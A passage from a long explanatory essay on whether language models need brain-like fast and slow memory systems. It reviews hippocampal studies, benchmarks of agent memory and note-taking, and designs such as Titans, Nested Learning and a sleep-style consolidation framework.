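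Saxena, Shobe and McNaughton tested this idea in 2022 on deeper networks that sort images into categories. They replayed mainly the old items that the network represented in a similar way to the new category. The networks learned the new category about as accurately as with full interleaving, using far fewer old examples. The factor by which replay shrank grew roughly in proportion to the number of unrelated categories the network had stored. If that pattern holds, a learner with a hundred equally large and unrelated areas of knowledge would need to rehearse about 1% of what it knows when it learns something in one of them. Human knowledge covers far more areas than that, so a brain could need to rehearse only a tiny fraction of what it knows.

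Rehearsing only similar items helps with a gap in the original theory, which relies on replaying old material but doesn't explain how a night's sleep could cover a lifetime of it. However, knowledge doesn't always divide neatly into branches. Many kinds of animals have males, for instance, so a new fact about males might require rehearsal in many branches at once. A learner also needs a way to find the similar items. A machine can search an index for them, but it isn't known how a sleeping brain would choose them.

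### Growing up with a damaged hippocampus

H.M. lost his hippocampus as an adult, after he had learned to speak, read and reason. People whose hippocampus was damaged in childhood provide a better test of whether anyone can become generally intelligent without a normal fast memory store.

In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and her colleagues described three young people with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. One was injured at birth, another by the age of four and the third at nine. All three had severe amnesia for everyday life. They had trouble finding their way around familiar places, keeping track of dates and appointments, and recalling what they had just done or heard. Yet they had attended ordinary schools, and their speech, literacy and factual knowledge were in the low average to average range. Vargha-Khadem's team concluded that only memory for episodes depends fully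 on the hippocampus, and that people can learn facts partly without it.

If that is right, a person can acquire language and a school education with a badly impaired memory for single events. This is a problem for premise 3, because it means the slow-learning system can learn a great deal by itself as long as the lessons are repeated often enough.

The main reply is that the three patients did not lose the whole system. Scans showed damage in the hippocampus, but some of its tissue remained, as did much of the surrounding cortex, which Scoville had removed in H.M. Tse and colleagues add that a young brain may reorganise after an injury. They also cite the patient E.P., who had much more extensive damage and learned essentially no new facts, and their own rats, which had lost about 90% of the hippocampus and failed to learn the flavours over many sessions. However, rats that lose the hippocampus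 as adults are a poor model of a child injured at birth, and Tse and colleagues suggested repeating the test in young animals.

The dispute matters less for machines than for anatomy. If surviving hippocampal tissue explains the result, a small and unreliable fast store was enough for them to learn at school. If the nearby cortex explains it, the fast learner doesn't have to be the hippocampus. On either explanation, the three young people may still have had something that learned faster than the rest of the neocortex, so their cases don't prove that one system is enough. But they do make it hard to argue that a mind needs good episodic memory before it can acquire broad knowledge. Their daily difficulties also suggest that the fast store is for remembering particular events, since they could learn general facts about the world but couldn't remember what had happened that morning.

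A more radical claim is that even adults with hippocampal damage can learn some new associations immediately. In fast mapping, a person sees an unfamiliar animal beside a familiar one and must work out which one an unfamiliar name refers to. According to *Decoding the Formation of New Semantics*, amnesic patients learned new names quickly this way, apparently with little or no help from the hippocampus. The same paper cites work that disputes this, so the claim is weak evidence for or against the need for two memory systems.

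### Memories that never leave

Premise 3 also requires consolidation, and neuroscientists disagree about whether memories of particular events ever become fully independent of the hippocampus.

The best-known alternative is multiple trace theory, which Lynn Nadel and Morris Moscovitch proposed in 1997. They proposed that the hippocampus stores another trace of an event each time a person recalls it. In their theory, general facts can become independent of the hippocampus, as in the older theory, but a detailed memory of an event depends on it for life. Older memories survive injury better because they have had time to accumulate more traces. If an injury independently destroys each trace with a probability of 90%, a memory with one trace has a 10% chance of surviving, while a memory with twenty traces has a chance of 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Recent memories therefore suffer most, as they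 would under consolidation, even though nothing has moved to the neocortex.

If an injury destroys the whole hippocampus, multiple trace theory predicts the loss of event memories of every age, while consolidation theory predicts that old ones will survive. Experiments have supported both predictions. Hugo Lehmann and colleagues reported in 2007 that rats lost their fear of a place after hippocampal damage no matter how old the memory was, which conflicts with Kim and Fanselow's 1992 result. Several teams have also failed to find that older memories survive better in the water maze, a pool in which rats learn the position of a hidden platform. The flavour experiment favours consolidation, because the rats kept spatial memories without a hippocampus. Tse and colleagues couldn't explain why their task gave a different answer from the water maze, though they suggested that the wells and landmarks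 in the arena might act as reminders.

The division into exactly two stages is also uncertain. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* bases a model on an experiment by Remondes and Schuman, who cut one of the pathways that carry information from the cortex into the hippocampus. Whether the rats kept their memory of a water maze depended on how long after learning the researchers made the cut. In the model, memories pass between parallel pathways within the hippocampal region, so consolidation may involve a series of transfers instead of just one.

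Weinan Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, keep the two systems but propose that memories are transferred between them to improve generalisation. In their model, one network stores experiences as in a notebook, and another learns from replays of them to predict new experiences. Too much replay can make these predictions worse, because the second network starts to fit chance details of past experiences as well as the regularities. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that the brain should consolidate a memory only as far as it helps generalisation, and leave the rest in the notebook.

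A simple estimate illustrates the point. Suppose a learner's expectation is off by an amount whose square averages 1, and a single observation contains random noise whose square averages N. If the learner moves a fraction f of the way from its expectation to the observation, the average squared error afterwards is

(1 − f)² + f² · N

With N = 1, the best choice is to move halfway toward the observation, which leaves an error of 0.5, while copying it leaves an error of 1. With N = 9, the best choice is to move a tenth of the way, which leaves an error of 0.9. Copying the observation then leaves an error of 9, nine times the error from learning nothing. So an experience that is mostly due to chance is worth remembering as an event but hardly worth building into general knowledge.

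Sun and colleagues offer a mathematical model, and nobody has shown that brains regulate replay in this way. But if either their theory or multiple trace theory is right, a lasting store of particular events is a normal part of memory. A language model that keeps a client's preferences in a file indefinitely would then be more like a brain than premise 3 implies. The premise's point about a slow store still applies to general skills, which both theories place in the neocortex.

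### From one design to a requirement

Even if the 1995 theory is correct in every detail about mammals, it doesn't follow that machines also need two memory systems.

Removing part of a brain shows what that particular brain depends on. A rat whose brain developed around a hippocampus can't learn flavours without one, but a brain or machine that developed differently might be able to. The number of species with a hippocampus is also weak evidence that learning requires two memory systems, because mammals inherited the hippocampus from a common ancestor and so count as one case. The evidence would be much stronger if several unrelated lineages had evolved the same pair of systems.

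Evolution also worked under limits that computers don't have. A brain can't keep an exact record of its past, stop for a month to relearn everything from the beginning, or restore yesterday's connections if learning goes badly. In *A Neural Network Model of Complementary Learning Systems*, Jun, Marupudi and colleagues (2025) criticise machine replay as biologically implausible because brains can't keep such records, but engineers have no reason to care whether replay is biologically plausible.

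Jun and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits in five stages, with two new digits each time, and measured how accurately a separate classifier could read the digits it reproduced. Trained in sequence, the network scored 67.8%. With an added memory modelled on the hippocampus, which regenerated patterns from earlier stages, it scored 89.7%. A network trained on all ten digits together scored 95.6%. The added memory recovered most of the accuracy lost in sequential training, but training on everything together, which brains cannot do, worked best. This is a very easy task by current standards, and the computation needed to train on everything together grows with the amount of material. Still, the result illustrates why a second memory system can be very useful to an animal but unnecessary for a company that can retrain on all its data in a data centre.

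Some of the limits return when a model has to learn on the job. A firm may not be allowed to keep its customers' conversations, and no developer would retrain a large model from scratch every night for every user. The argument from evolution is therefore stronger for an assistant that learns privately and continuously than for a model its developer updates twice a year.

### The reply that the conflict is mathematical

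Defenders of the theory argue that the division of labour solves a problem in learning itself, and that researchers merely happened to find the solution in biology. This is a better argument than the appeal to evolution.

In *Memory as a Constructive Process*, McClelland asks why the neocortex doesn't make bigger changes to its connections and store new things at once. His answer, as in the 1995 paper, is that large changes would lose the general structure and overwrite old knowledge. Neither problem depends on neurons, so running the network on a computer chip doesn't remove them.

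The brain also seems to have the two learning speeds that the argument requires. McClelland cites work by Ronald Racine's team, who repeatedly stimulated connections to strengthen them. Connections in the hippocampus quickly reached their maximum strength, while those in the neocortex strengthened gradually, changing very little each time.

In *Episodic looking*, Rawlinson and Kowadlo (2026) describe a "fundamental contradiction" in machines between generalising and adapting continuously to recent input. They paired a frozen image-recognition network with a small, fast-learning one that adjusts how the frozen network interprets each picture. The pair resisted forgetting better than the image network did when it had to keep learning alone. It also generalised better from a few examples than other continual learners did, though its overall accuracy in continual learning was slightly worse than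 theirs. Rawlinson and Kowadlo suspect that the frozen network's fixed knowledge limited the pair, and they plan to replay the fast network's memories to the frozen one. The results modestly support both halves of the theory, but they come from a small test that the paper describes as a feasibility study.

The mathematical reply applies in principle to shared weights in a network of any size. But it assumes that the new material conflicts with the old, that nothing else constrains the training, and that new experiences can be stored only in the weights. The first assumption did not hold for the cardinal and the trout, because they fit what the network had already learned. The second does not hold when training penalises changes in a model's old behaviour, as in the experiments with self-generated text, which needed no store of past episodes. The third does not hold when a model can keep a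 record in its context window or a file.

So the argument establishes that a learner needs a way to store a single surprising event without forcing it into shared weights, and some protection for old knowledge when those weights do change. It doesn't establish that the store has to be a hippocampus-like network, or that the protection has to come from replay from that network. A large pretrained model is also better placed than the rat in its first month, because it starts with schemas for almost everything people have written about. The trade-off will hurt it most on material that needs a new dimension, such as a field that appeared after its training ended or a firm's way of working that is unlike any other's.

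## How well context, retrieval and notes replace learning in tests

A frozen model that meets unfamiliar material has only its context window and its notes to learn with. Premise 4 is that these are not equivalent to the brain's two memory systems. Whether this is true depends on what the notes have to do. For example, a model that keeps the books for a small company should recall in June what the owner told it in March. When the company changes banks, the model should switch to the new account. It should close the books faster, and with fewer mistakes, in its tenth month than in its first. When the company opens a shop, the model's experience should help it with accounts it has never kept before.

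A good system for storing and retrieving notes might be enough for recalling facts and keeping them up to date, but in complementary learning systems theory, getting better with practice and carrying skill over to new work depend on consolidation. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes testing retrieval from testing whether an agent has learned, and concludes that current agents can't reliably improve over long deployments.

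### Remembering earlier sessions

LongMemEval is a widely used test of recall. *Memanto* (2026) describes it as 500 questions in six categories, including users' preferences, changed facts and the timing of events. The answers are in chat histories that can exceed a million tokens over hundreds of sessions. *Memanto* also reports that as context windows grow, scores on such tests depend more on how well the model reasons and less on the memory system, because a model that can read the whole history at once hardly needs one.

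*Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) used LongMemEval's material but limited how much the model could keep. Claude Opus 5.5 went through ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long. Every night it rewrote its notes from the day's transcript. The notes could hold 19,500 tokens after the first night and 117,000 after the tenth, about 9% of everything the model had seen. Using only these notes, it answered 76% of the answerable questions correctly, and 71% of those that needed facts from several sessions. Facts from ten nights earlier were no harder for it than recent ones.

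Without the nightly rewrite, the model kept only the most recent messages that fitted and scored 14%. This is a weak baseline, because by the last night the limit left room for less than one day of conversation. The result shows that a model can condense ten days of conversation into useful notes, but it rests on only three conversation histories, and Zou didn't test whether notes beat searching the full record.

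*LongMemEval-V2* (2026) tests memory of work instead of chats. Its 451 questions are about the logs of an agent that carries out tasks on websites, and each question comes with 100 to 498 logs, or 25 to 115 million tokens. No current context window holds that much, so the memory system has to find the relevant parts. Some questions are about procedures and known pitfalls that a new colleague would have to learn. But the test only asks about past work and doesn't have the agent do the next task.

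### When the facts change

An agent's memory often contains both the old and the new version of a fact, and the agent has to use the right one. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tests this in a simulated world, where the agent succeeds at the harder tasks only if it acts on the latest value. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) requires answers that combine information from several sessions without relying on memories that later sessions have made invalid. Its memory agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, though, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

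Zou's experiment includes a related test on a recent model. Before the nightly rewrite, a program changed details in some of the day's messages to plausible wrong ones. Zou was testing whether distorted replay would make the notes more general, as one theory of dreaming predicts, but it didn't. With 40% of messages altered, the model often saw both the correct and the altered form of a fact. It answered 40% of questions about such facts correctly, compared with 75% when nothing had been altered. It did much better when the program inserted passages of *Moby-Dick*, which it recognised as out of place and left out of its notes. The model may well have similar trouble with outdated facts, since they are more like plausible errors than stray passages from a novel.

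*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) includes a longer task in which the facts change. An agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, where column names are obscure and some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share it leaves unused. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

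The best system on this task was Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. It saved 55.1% of its queries on average, and 20.5% when the researchers gave it no memory of earlier questions. To compare tasks, they divide the improvement by the most the system could have improved:

(0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205) ≈ 0.44

Memory gave the agent 44% of the possible gain, even though some of its knowledge became outdated along the way. Asawa and colleagues also saw frontier systems keep early, incorrect beliefs after feedback had shown their answers were wrong.

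### Getting better with practice

The other five tasks in the benchmark are tracking radio channels, forecasting furniture sales, estimating survival from clinical studies, playing poker against exploitable opponents and working in one codebase. Each is a series of 12 to 120 problems with hidden regularities that the model couldn't know from pretraining. Outside experts checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience should help with them. The table gives the average gain over all six tasks, as a percentage of the possible gain. The confidence intervals are about 3 to 9 points either way. Codex has no interval because it ran fewer times.

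| How the system remembers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the whole history in context | 25.4 | 20.1 | 6.2 |
| Rewrites a notepad as it works | 18.2 | 7.8 | 9.4 |
| Extracts and retrieves memories (Mem0) | – | 20.2 | – |
| Updates a "playbook" after each problem (ACE) | – | 8.6 | – |
| Coding agent that summarises long sessions (Claude Code or Codex) | 23.9 | 14.6 | – |

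Keeping everything in context generally worked at least as well as the special memory systems. Mem0 matched it on GPT-5.4, while ACE gained less than half as much and cost about $63 a run, compared with $18 for the plain history. The maximum gain requires a perfect score, which in sales forecasting means no error at all, so a gain of 25% doesn't mean that the model learned a quarter of what a person would.

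The gains varied widely between tasks. GPT-5.4 raised its score at tracking radio channels from 19.8 to 46.2 by remembering channels that had gone quiet. The top system overall learned very little in poker, the clinical studies or the codebase. The notepad lowered Sonnet 4.6's poker score from about 317 to 115, but the researchers ran the version without memory only once, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

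Asawa and colleagues also measured how much of each gain came on the first problem after conditions changed, when a system can rely only on its earlier experience. Almost none of the gain for GPT-5.4 with its full history came on that first problem. It adapted to each new situation but carried little over to the next. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most but was slower to take in new information. The stability-plasticity dilemma therefore also appears in systems whose weights never change.

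### As the context fills

Full histories did well in these tests partly because the series were short. In *Position*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) argue that a frozen model can't rely on context alone, because long contexts take a lot of compute and performance worsens as the context grows. They cite a 2025 study by Hong and colleagues for the drop in performance.

Recent experiments with agents have had mixed results. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave models logs of earlier attempts at AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated phone apps. Qwen3.5-27B completed 73% of the tasks with all the logs in context, 65 to 68% with smaller selections and 66% with none. But when Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, ran agents through a long series of puzzles in a single conversation, two of the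 three got worse as the conversation grew. The paper attributes this mainly to the software repeatedly summarising its contents.

Even when the full history fits in the context window, a model may not weigh it well. Asawa and colleagues found that models with the full history relied too much on the latest problems and too little on older ones that had become relevant again. None of these experiments varied only the length of the record, so they don't show at what point a growing record starts to do more harm than good.

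### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the ARC Prize Foundation, tests systems on unfamiliar games. A system has to figure out how each game works by playing it, and ARC Prize compares the number of actions it takes with a human baseline.

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model, carries out its actions and controls what it can see of its earlier work. With the standard harness, the model carries forward notes that it chooses to keep during a game. Another harness, Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own context management, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests in a form that outsiders can't read and compacts long conversations. In September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with Provider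 Adapter. The test cost about $26,000 with the standard harness and $19,000 with Provider Adapter.

The weights were the same in both cases, so the 37-point difference came from how the software handled the model's earlier work. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with Provider Adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none. Astra presumably had little reasoning to preserve at that setting, which suggests that much of the gain came from the continuous conversation. With selected notes, the model has to predict early in a game which observations will matter later.

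OpenAI had reported a similar effect two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that retaining reasoning and turning on compaction let GPT-5.6 Sol finish all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. But the model's weights matter too, since Sol scored 7.8% on the standard harness and Astra scored 62.7%. TNW notes that many people instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness.

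Astra's result is good evidence that a frozen model can learn something new and use it at once. ARC Prize found that Astra turned the games into compact sets of logical rules, and that on 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person tested. The result is much weaker evidence about lasting memory. Both harnesses keep information outside the weights, so the gap between their scores reflects a difference between two fast stores and doesn't measure what consolidation would add. Each harness also serves the model within a single game, so the scores don't show whether Astra would remember the game a month later or learn the next one faster for having played it. A game with fixed rules and quick feedback is also easier to condense into a few lines than most jobs.

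### Carrying skill over to new tasks

Lenton and colleagues tested both kinds of lasting benefit on the older and easier ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Each puzzle type has a hidden rule that turns one grid of numbers into another. The learner sees a stream of 200 puzzles, eight from each of 25 types, and a type can be absent for up to 141 puzzles. The grid is new every time, so the learner can reuse a stored rule but not a stored answer.

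For each puzzle, the learner can submit an answer or request a worked example. The penalty is 1 point for each wrong answer or example and 16 for failing the puzzle. After the stream, the researchers stop all learning and give two tests, one with new puzzles of the same 25 types and the other with 100 types the learner has never seen. They compare its penalties with those of the same learner without its accumulated experience. If it averages 8 points a puzzle without that experience and 6 with it, the experience has reduced its penalty by 25%.

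The experiment used several versions of Qwen3.5-9B, a model with about 9 billion weights. One version trained a low-rank adapter between puzzles to imitate the replies of a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash.

| What the learner keeps | Saved on types it has met | Saved on new types |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| The examples it bought, shown again free | 37% | −1% |
| One tested program per type, stored by purpose-built software | 65% | 3% |
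| All the files the stronger model saved, placed in the prompt | 64% | 2% |
| Weights trained on the stronger model's replies | 57% | 29% |

Good files worked as well as training the weights on familiar types of puzzle, but only training the weights gave a clear saving on new types. The researchers also asked GLM-5.3 Flash to write its student a letter with whatever would help most on future puzzles, including new types. The student read the letter before every puzzle but did no better on the new types.

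Stronger models made better use of their own notes, but mostly on familiar puzzle types. Over three runs, GLM-5.3 Flash saved 25% on familiar types and about 8% on new ones. GPT-6 Luna saved nothing measurable in three publicly available harnesses with their standard instructions. When the researchers asked it after every puzzle to write down anything that might help later, it saved 42% on familiar types in one harness and nothing measurable in the other two. When they told it to write a program for each type, check it against the examples and reuse it, it saved 62 to 72% on familiar types, depending on the harness, and nothing measurable on new ones.

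This comparison has several limits. Some of what Qwen learned was how to operate the harness software. Before training, it solved 18 of the 100 new puzzle types in the harness but 31 in a simpler setup without tools. After training it solved 47 to 52, so it also learned something about the puzzles. The method needed a stronger teacher, and the researchers' attempts to train the weights by reinforcement learning or self-distillation failed. They didn't train the weights of any larger model. Lenton's employer builds agent systems, although the three harnesses in the study come from other developers.

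Zou's notes did carry over to later tasks, in a more modest sense. Over the ten days, the simulated user mentioned personal facts in passing, such as having only 15 minutes free at a time. Claude Opus 5.5 later acted on 64% of these facts in similar tasks and 53% in different ones, compared with 8% when it kept only recent messages. The model already knew how to split a job into short parts and needed the notes only to know when to do so. Qwen's puzzle notes, by contrast, couldn't give Qwen a general skill it lacked.

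This evidence supports a narrower form of premise 4. For recurring tasks, a well-kept file can replace much of what consolidation does. But language models with notes lack a way to turn experience into general skill, and in the one direct comparison, with a small model, text didn't make up for that.

### How written memory fails

Some notes don't reach the model when it needs them. Lenton and colleagues tracked how GLM-5.3 Flash used its notes in one harness. The model saved a rule in words for each of the 25 puzzle types, but the harness displayed at most six notes at the start of each puzzle and chose them before the puzzle's type was known. The model returned to a type it had notes on 154 times, and the right note was on display for only 40 of those returns. It used 10.6% of its budget on those 40 and 23.7% on the others, which is about what it used with no memory. It could have searched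 its notes, but did so on only 43 of the 154 returns.

Consolidating the notes doesn't help if the software's conditions for it are too strict. Another of the harnesses, openclaw, has a built-in "dreaming" process that moves a memory into the permanent file only after the agent has searched for it several times. It ran every hour and never moved anything. This was partly because the researchers had left openclaw's memory search without a working connection, but a shorter run with search configured also moved nothing.

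A model can also have the right information and not apply it, as Asawa and colleagues show with an agent in the clinical-studies task. The agent goes through 20 studies and estimates survival for the same 36 groups of patients each time. No study measures every variable, so the agent has to fill the gaps from earlier ones. By Study 15 it had seen data on family history and cognitive test scores (Study 1), the level of a protein (Study 5) and years of education (Study 9). It noticed that Study 15 resembled an earlier study and sensibly reused that study's model. But the new data lacked the variables that defined 28 of the 36 groups. The agent dismissed those groups as "cohort definitions from a different study schema that don't apply here" and submitted the same three numbers for every one of them, although the evidence it needed was in its record.

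Other notes get worse as the model revises them. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 puzzles that it could solve without memory, and had it write lessons from them, updating the lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all 19 at once, it still solved them all. Part of the drop may come from choosing only puzzles the model had solved, since it could have solved some by luck. In a repeat with 33 puzzles and ten runs, average accuracy still fell from 58.5% to 38.5%.

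The same team let stronger agents freely inspect, revise and delete their own notes over 400 steps. The table shows the agents' accuracy in percent.

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models improved at first and then declined. Only Claude Sonnet 5 ended with notes that were better than none. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to lessons that no longer include the conditions under which they apply, lessons that merge unrelated kinds of problem, and overfitting when the examples are too similar.

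This seems to conflict with Zou's result, where nightly rewriting helped a great deal, but the tasks differ. Zou's model mostly kept particular facts about people and rewrote its notes only ten times, while Zhang's models had to extract general rules, which are easier to distort than facts such as dates. Zou's comparison also discarded the original messages, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that keeping the original records was competitive with distilling them into lessons. In one of their experiments, agents that could choose what to do with their records mostly kept them, and were twice as accurate as agents that had to condense them every time. A similar approach follows from the theory of Sun and colleagues, in which the brain consolidates only what helps it generalise and leaves the rest in a notebook.

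### What the tests leave out

The longest of these experiments are short compared with a job. Zou's test covered ten days, Asawa and colleagues' longest series has 120 problems, and Zhang and colleagues stopped at 400 steps, when the notes were getting worse. It is unknown whether the notes would have recovered, levelled off or become useless over the following months. The logs in *LongMemEval-V2* may amount to months of web tasks, but the benchmark tests what a system can find in them, not whether it has become better at the work.

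Feedback in the tests is also unusually clear, since the learner usually gets a score or finds out at once whether its answer was right. At work, a bookkeeper may hear about a mistake a year later from an auditor, and a video editor may only notice that a client has stopped calling. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) comes closer to real work. Its agents do a series of machine-learning research tasks, in which they form hypotheses, run code and choose a solution within a fixed budget. The benchmark measures both the result and how earlier tasks change the way the agents start and explore later ones. But every task still ends with a measurable outcome.

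The newest models are mostly missing from these tests too. Asawa and colleagues tested no model released after the spring of 2026 and no system that updates its weights, while Lenton and colleagues trained the weights of only a small model. The tests therefore don't show whether a stronger model would write notes good enough to close the gap on new tasks, or whether training its weights would help it as much as it helped Qwen. Most of the tests also lack a human comparison. To settle Patel's dispute with his critics, someone would have to give a model and a newly hired assistant the same client for six months, with the same file access and feedback, and compare their work at the end, which none of these tests does.

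## Building fast memory and consolidation into language models

Notes can carry facts from one day to the next, but in the one direct comparison on new kinds of task, only changing the weights helped. Several teams therefore want the network to keep changing while people use it. Ali Behrouz, a researcher at Google, has worked on three such designs, each closer to complementary learning systems theory than the last. Titans adds a fast memory, Nested Learning adds memories that learn at several speeds, and the sleep framework moves what the faster memories hold into slower ones. Other teams borrow less from the brain and let models write their own training data or edit their own weights.

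### Titans: a memory that changes as it reads

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) limits attention to a short stretch of text, because attention over a long text takes a lot of computation, and adds a small second network to store information from earlier text. The weights of this network, called a neural memory, keep changing while the model processes text.

The memory M learns to produce each input's value v from its key k, the same kinds of lists that attention uses. Its error ℓ is the sum of the squared differences between M(k) and v. A large gradient means that the memory predicted badly, so the input counts as surprising. The program then updates the memory:

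S_t = η_t · S_(t−1) − θ_t · (gradient of ℓ)

M_t = (1 − α_t) · M_(t−1) + S_t

S_t is the change at step t, and θ_t sets how strongly the current surprise contributes to it. The number η_t sets how much of the previous change carries over, on the theory that what follows a surprising event is often worth remembering too. The number α_t sets how much of the old content fades, and a value of 1 clears the memory. The model computes all three numbers from the input, using rules it learned before release.

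Suppose the memory is a single weight, initially 0, and both the key and the value are 1. The squared error is 1 and its gradient is −2. With a learning rate θ = 0.1 and nothing carried over from earlier updates, the weight rises to 0.2. If the weight had started at 0.9, the gradient would have been −0.2 and the weight would have risen by only 0.02. The memory therefore changes little when it already predicts an input well.

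Behrouz and colleagues built models with 170 million to 760 million weights and trained them on 15 or 30 billion tokens. In one test, the models had to find a particular word hidden in a long stretch of filler text. The table shows the percentage of the time that each model found it. The three rival designs also compress what they read into a memory of fixed size.

| Model | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
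|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 78.8 | 28.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Mamba2 | 42.2 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeltaNet | 46.2 | 20.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Titans, memory alone | 90.4 | 89.4 | 85.8 | 80.6 |
| Titans, memory feeding attention | 98.2 | 98.2 | 95.6 | 95.2 |

The comparison leaves out models with ordinary attention over the whole text, which don't have to compress 16,000 tokens. Titans did beat an ordinary attention model of the same size on general language tests, with an average accuracy of 52.5% against 48.6%. Removing the fading lowered the memory's score on long texts from 92.7% to 85.6%, and removing the carried-over surprise lowered it to 87.1%.

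A small Titans model beat much larger ones, including GPT-4, on BABILong, a test of reasoning over facts scattered through very long documents. But the researchers had fine-tuned the small model for the test. In their later paper on sleep, Behrouz and colleagues report that all the small models they compared did much worse without fine-tuning.

*Titans Revisited* (Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri, 2025) rebuilt Titans from its written description, since Google had released no code, and tried several options where the description was unclear. The memory helped in their tests, but not always enough to beat established models. In predicting which film a person would watch next, it raised the model's ranking score from 0.342 to 0.437, still below the 0.445 of an existing recommendation model. Di Nepi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the way Titans cuts text into chunks, which in their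 tests were usually only 32 to 128 tokens long.

In their most relevant experiment, Di Nepi and colleagues tested whether the memory alone can keep learning. They trained a model on 30% of a collection of news articles, froze everything except the memory, and kept updating it. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and after that it slowly got worse. They concluded that memory updates alone were "insufficient for meaningful test-time learning". They suspect that the frozen parts go on producing the same kinds of keys and values while the memory moves away from them. The result shows that a network doesn't become a continual learner just because some of its weights change in use. However, the models were very weak, guessing hidden words correctly less than 6% of the time, so the experiment doesn't show what a large version would do.

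Such a memory also tends not to last. According to *ATLAS* (2025), which presents a later design of this type, typically no learning or skill carries over to a new context once the software clears the memory. The paper therefore uses the term "test time memorization" instead of "test time training". Titans provides a fast store that is larger than the context window and takes less compute, but it has no slow store to pass its contents to, so the consolidation rate *C* in the equations of the 1995 theory is still zero.

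### Nested Learning: blocks that learn at different speeds

*Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a standard language model as having two memories at opposite extremes. Attention loses everything when the context ends, while the feedforward layers, which hold much of the knowledge from training, never change after release. Nested Learning, which Behrouz and Mirrokni developed with Meisam Razaviyayn and Peilin Zhong, adds memory between these extremes with a chain of feedforward blocks that each update at their own rate.

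Let W be a block's weights, C the number of steps between its updates, and g_t the gradient of the model's error at step t. The rule is

- if the current step is a multiple of C, W becomes W − (the sum of η · g_t over the last C steps)
- at every other step, W stays as it is

where η is the learning rate. In the sleep paper, Behrouz and colleagues illustrate the chain with blocks that update every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps. Over 10,000 steps, the fast block changes ten times, the middle block twice and the slow block once.

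Suppose such a model reads legal texts for 3,000 steps and then switches to medicine. By step 6,000 the fast block has had three updates from law and three from medicine, and the later ones may have overwritten much of the law. The middle block last changed at step 5,000, in an update based on 3,000 steps of law and 2,000 of medicine. The slow block hasn't changed since before the legal texts. When it updates at step 10,000, 30% of the steps behind the update will have been law. The model can therefore lose something from the fast block and still have a trace of it in a slower one.

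A single update of the slow block averages ten times as many steps as an update of the fast block, much as the slow neocortex averages over many experiences in the 1995 theory. But each block learns directly from the incoming text, and nothing in the chain corresponds to the hippocampus later replaying a stored event mixed with older ones.

The chain delays forgetting but doesn't prevent it. At step 10,000 all three blocks change at once, and Behrouz and colleagues warn that catastrophic forgetting can still happen when the updates coincide. *Nested Learning* (2025), the paper behind the Google post, describes forgetting as "a natural consequence of compression". On this view, a network of limited size has to lose some old information to make room for new information, however well its updates are timed.

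To test the idea, the team built Hope, a version of Titans that adds such a chain and can also change how it updates its own memory. Behrouz and Mirrokni report that Hope predicted text better and scored higher on tests of common sense than Titans and a standard attention model. It also outperformed TTT and Mamba2 at finding items in long texts. Their post charts these results without giving exact figures. The tests mostly measure general language ability and memory within one long text, so a model can do well on them without learning anything that lasts.

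### The sleep framework

Behrouz and colleagues add the missing transfer in their paper on sleep, first released in September 2025, with a fuller version in 2026. They argue that a chain of blocks isn't enough because it stores everything in the same limited capacity and strengthens only what the current text calls up. Their model alternates between waking, when it takes in new input, and sleep, when it processes only what it has already stored.

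Sleep starts whenever a block is due for an update, which would overwrite some of what that block has learned. For the fast block, it goes as follows:

1. The program calculates the block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It opens a small group of unused weights in the next slower block.
3. It trains only these new weights, until the model with the update gives nearly the same outputs as the model without it.
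4. It applies the update, switches on the new weights in the slower block, and clears any extra weights that earlier sleeps had added to the fast block.

With updates every 1,000 and 10,000 steps, the faster block transfers its knowledge ten times before the slower one changes its main weights. The old weights stay frozen during each transfer, so the transfer can't overwrite them. The new group of weights still has its full ability to learn, and its low-rank form, the same as a LoRA adapter's, keeps it small.

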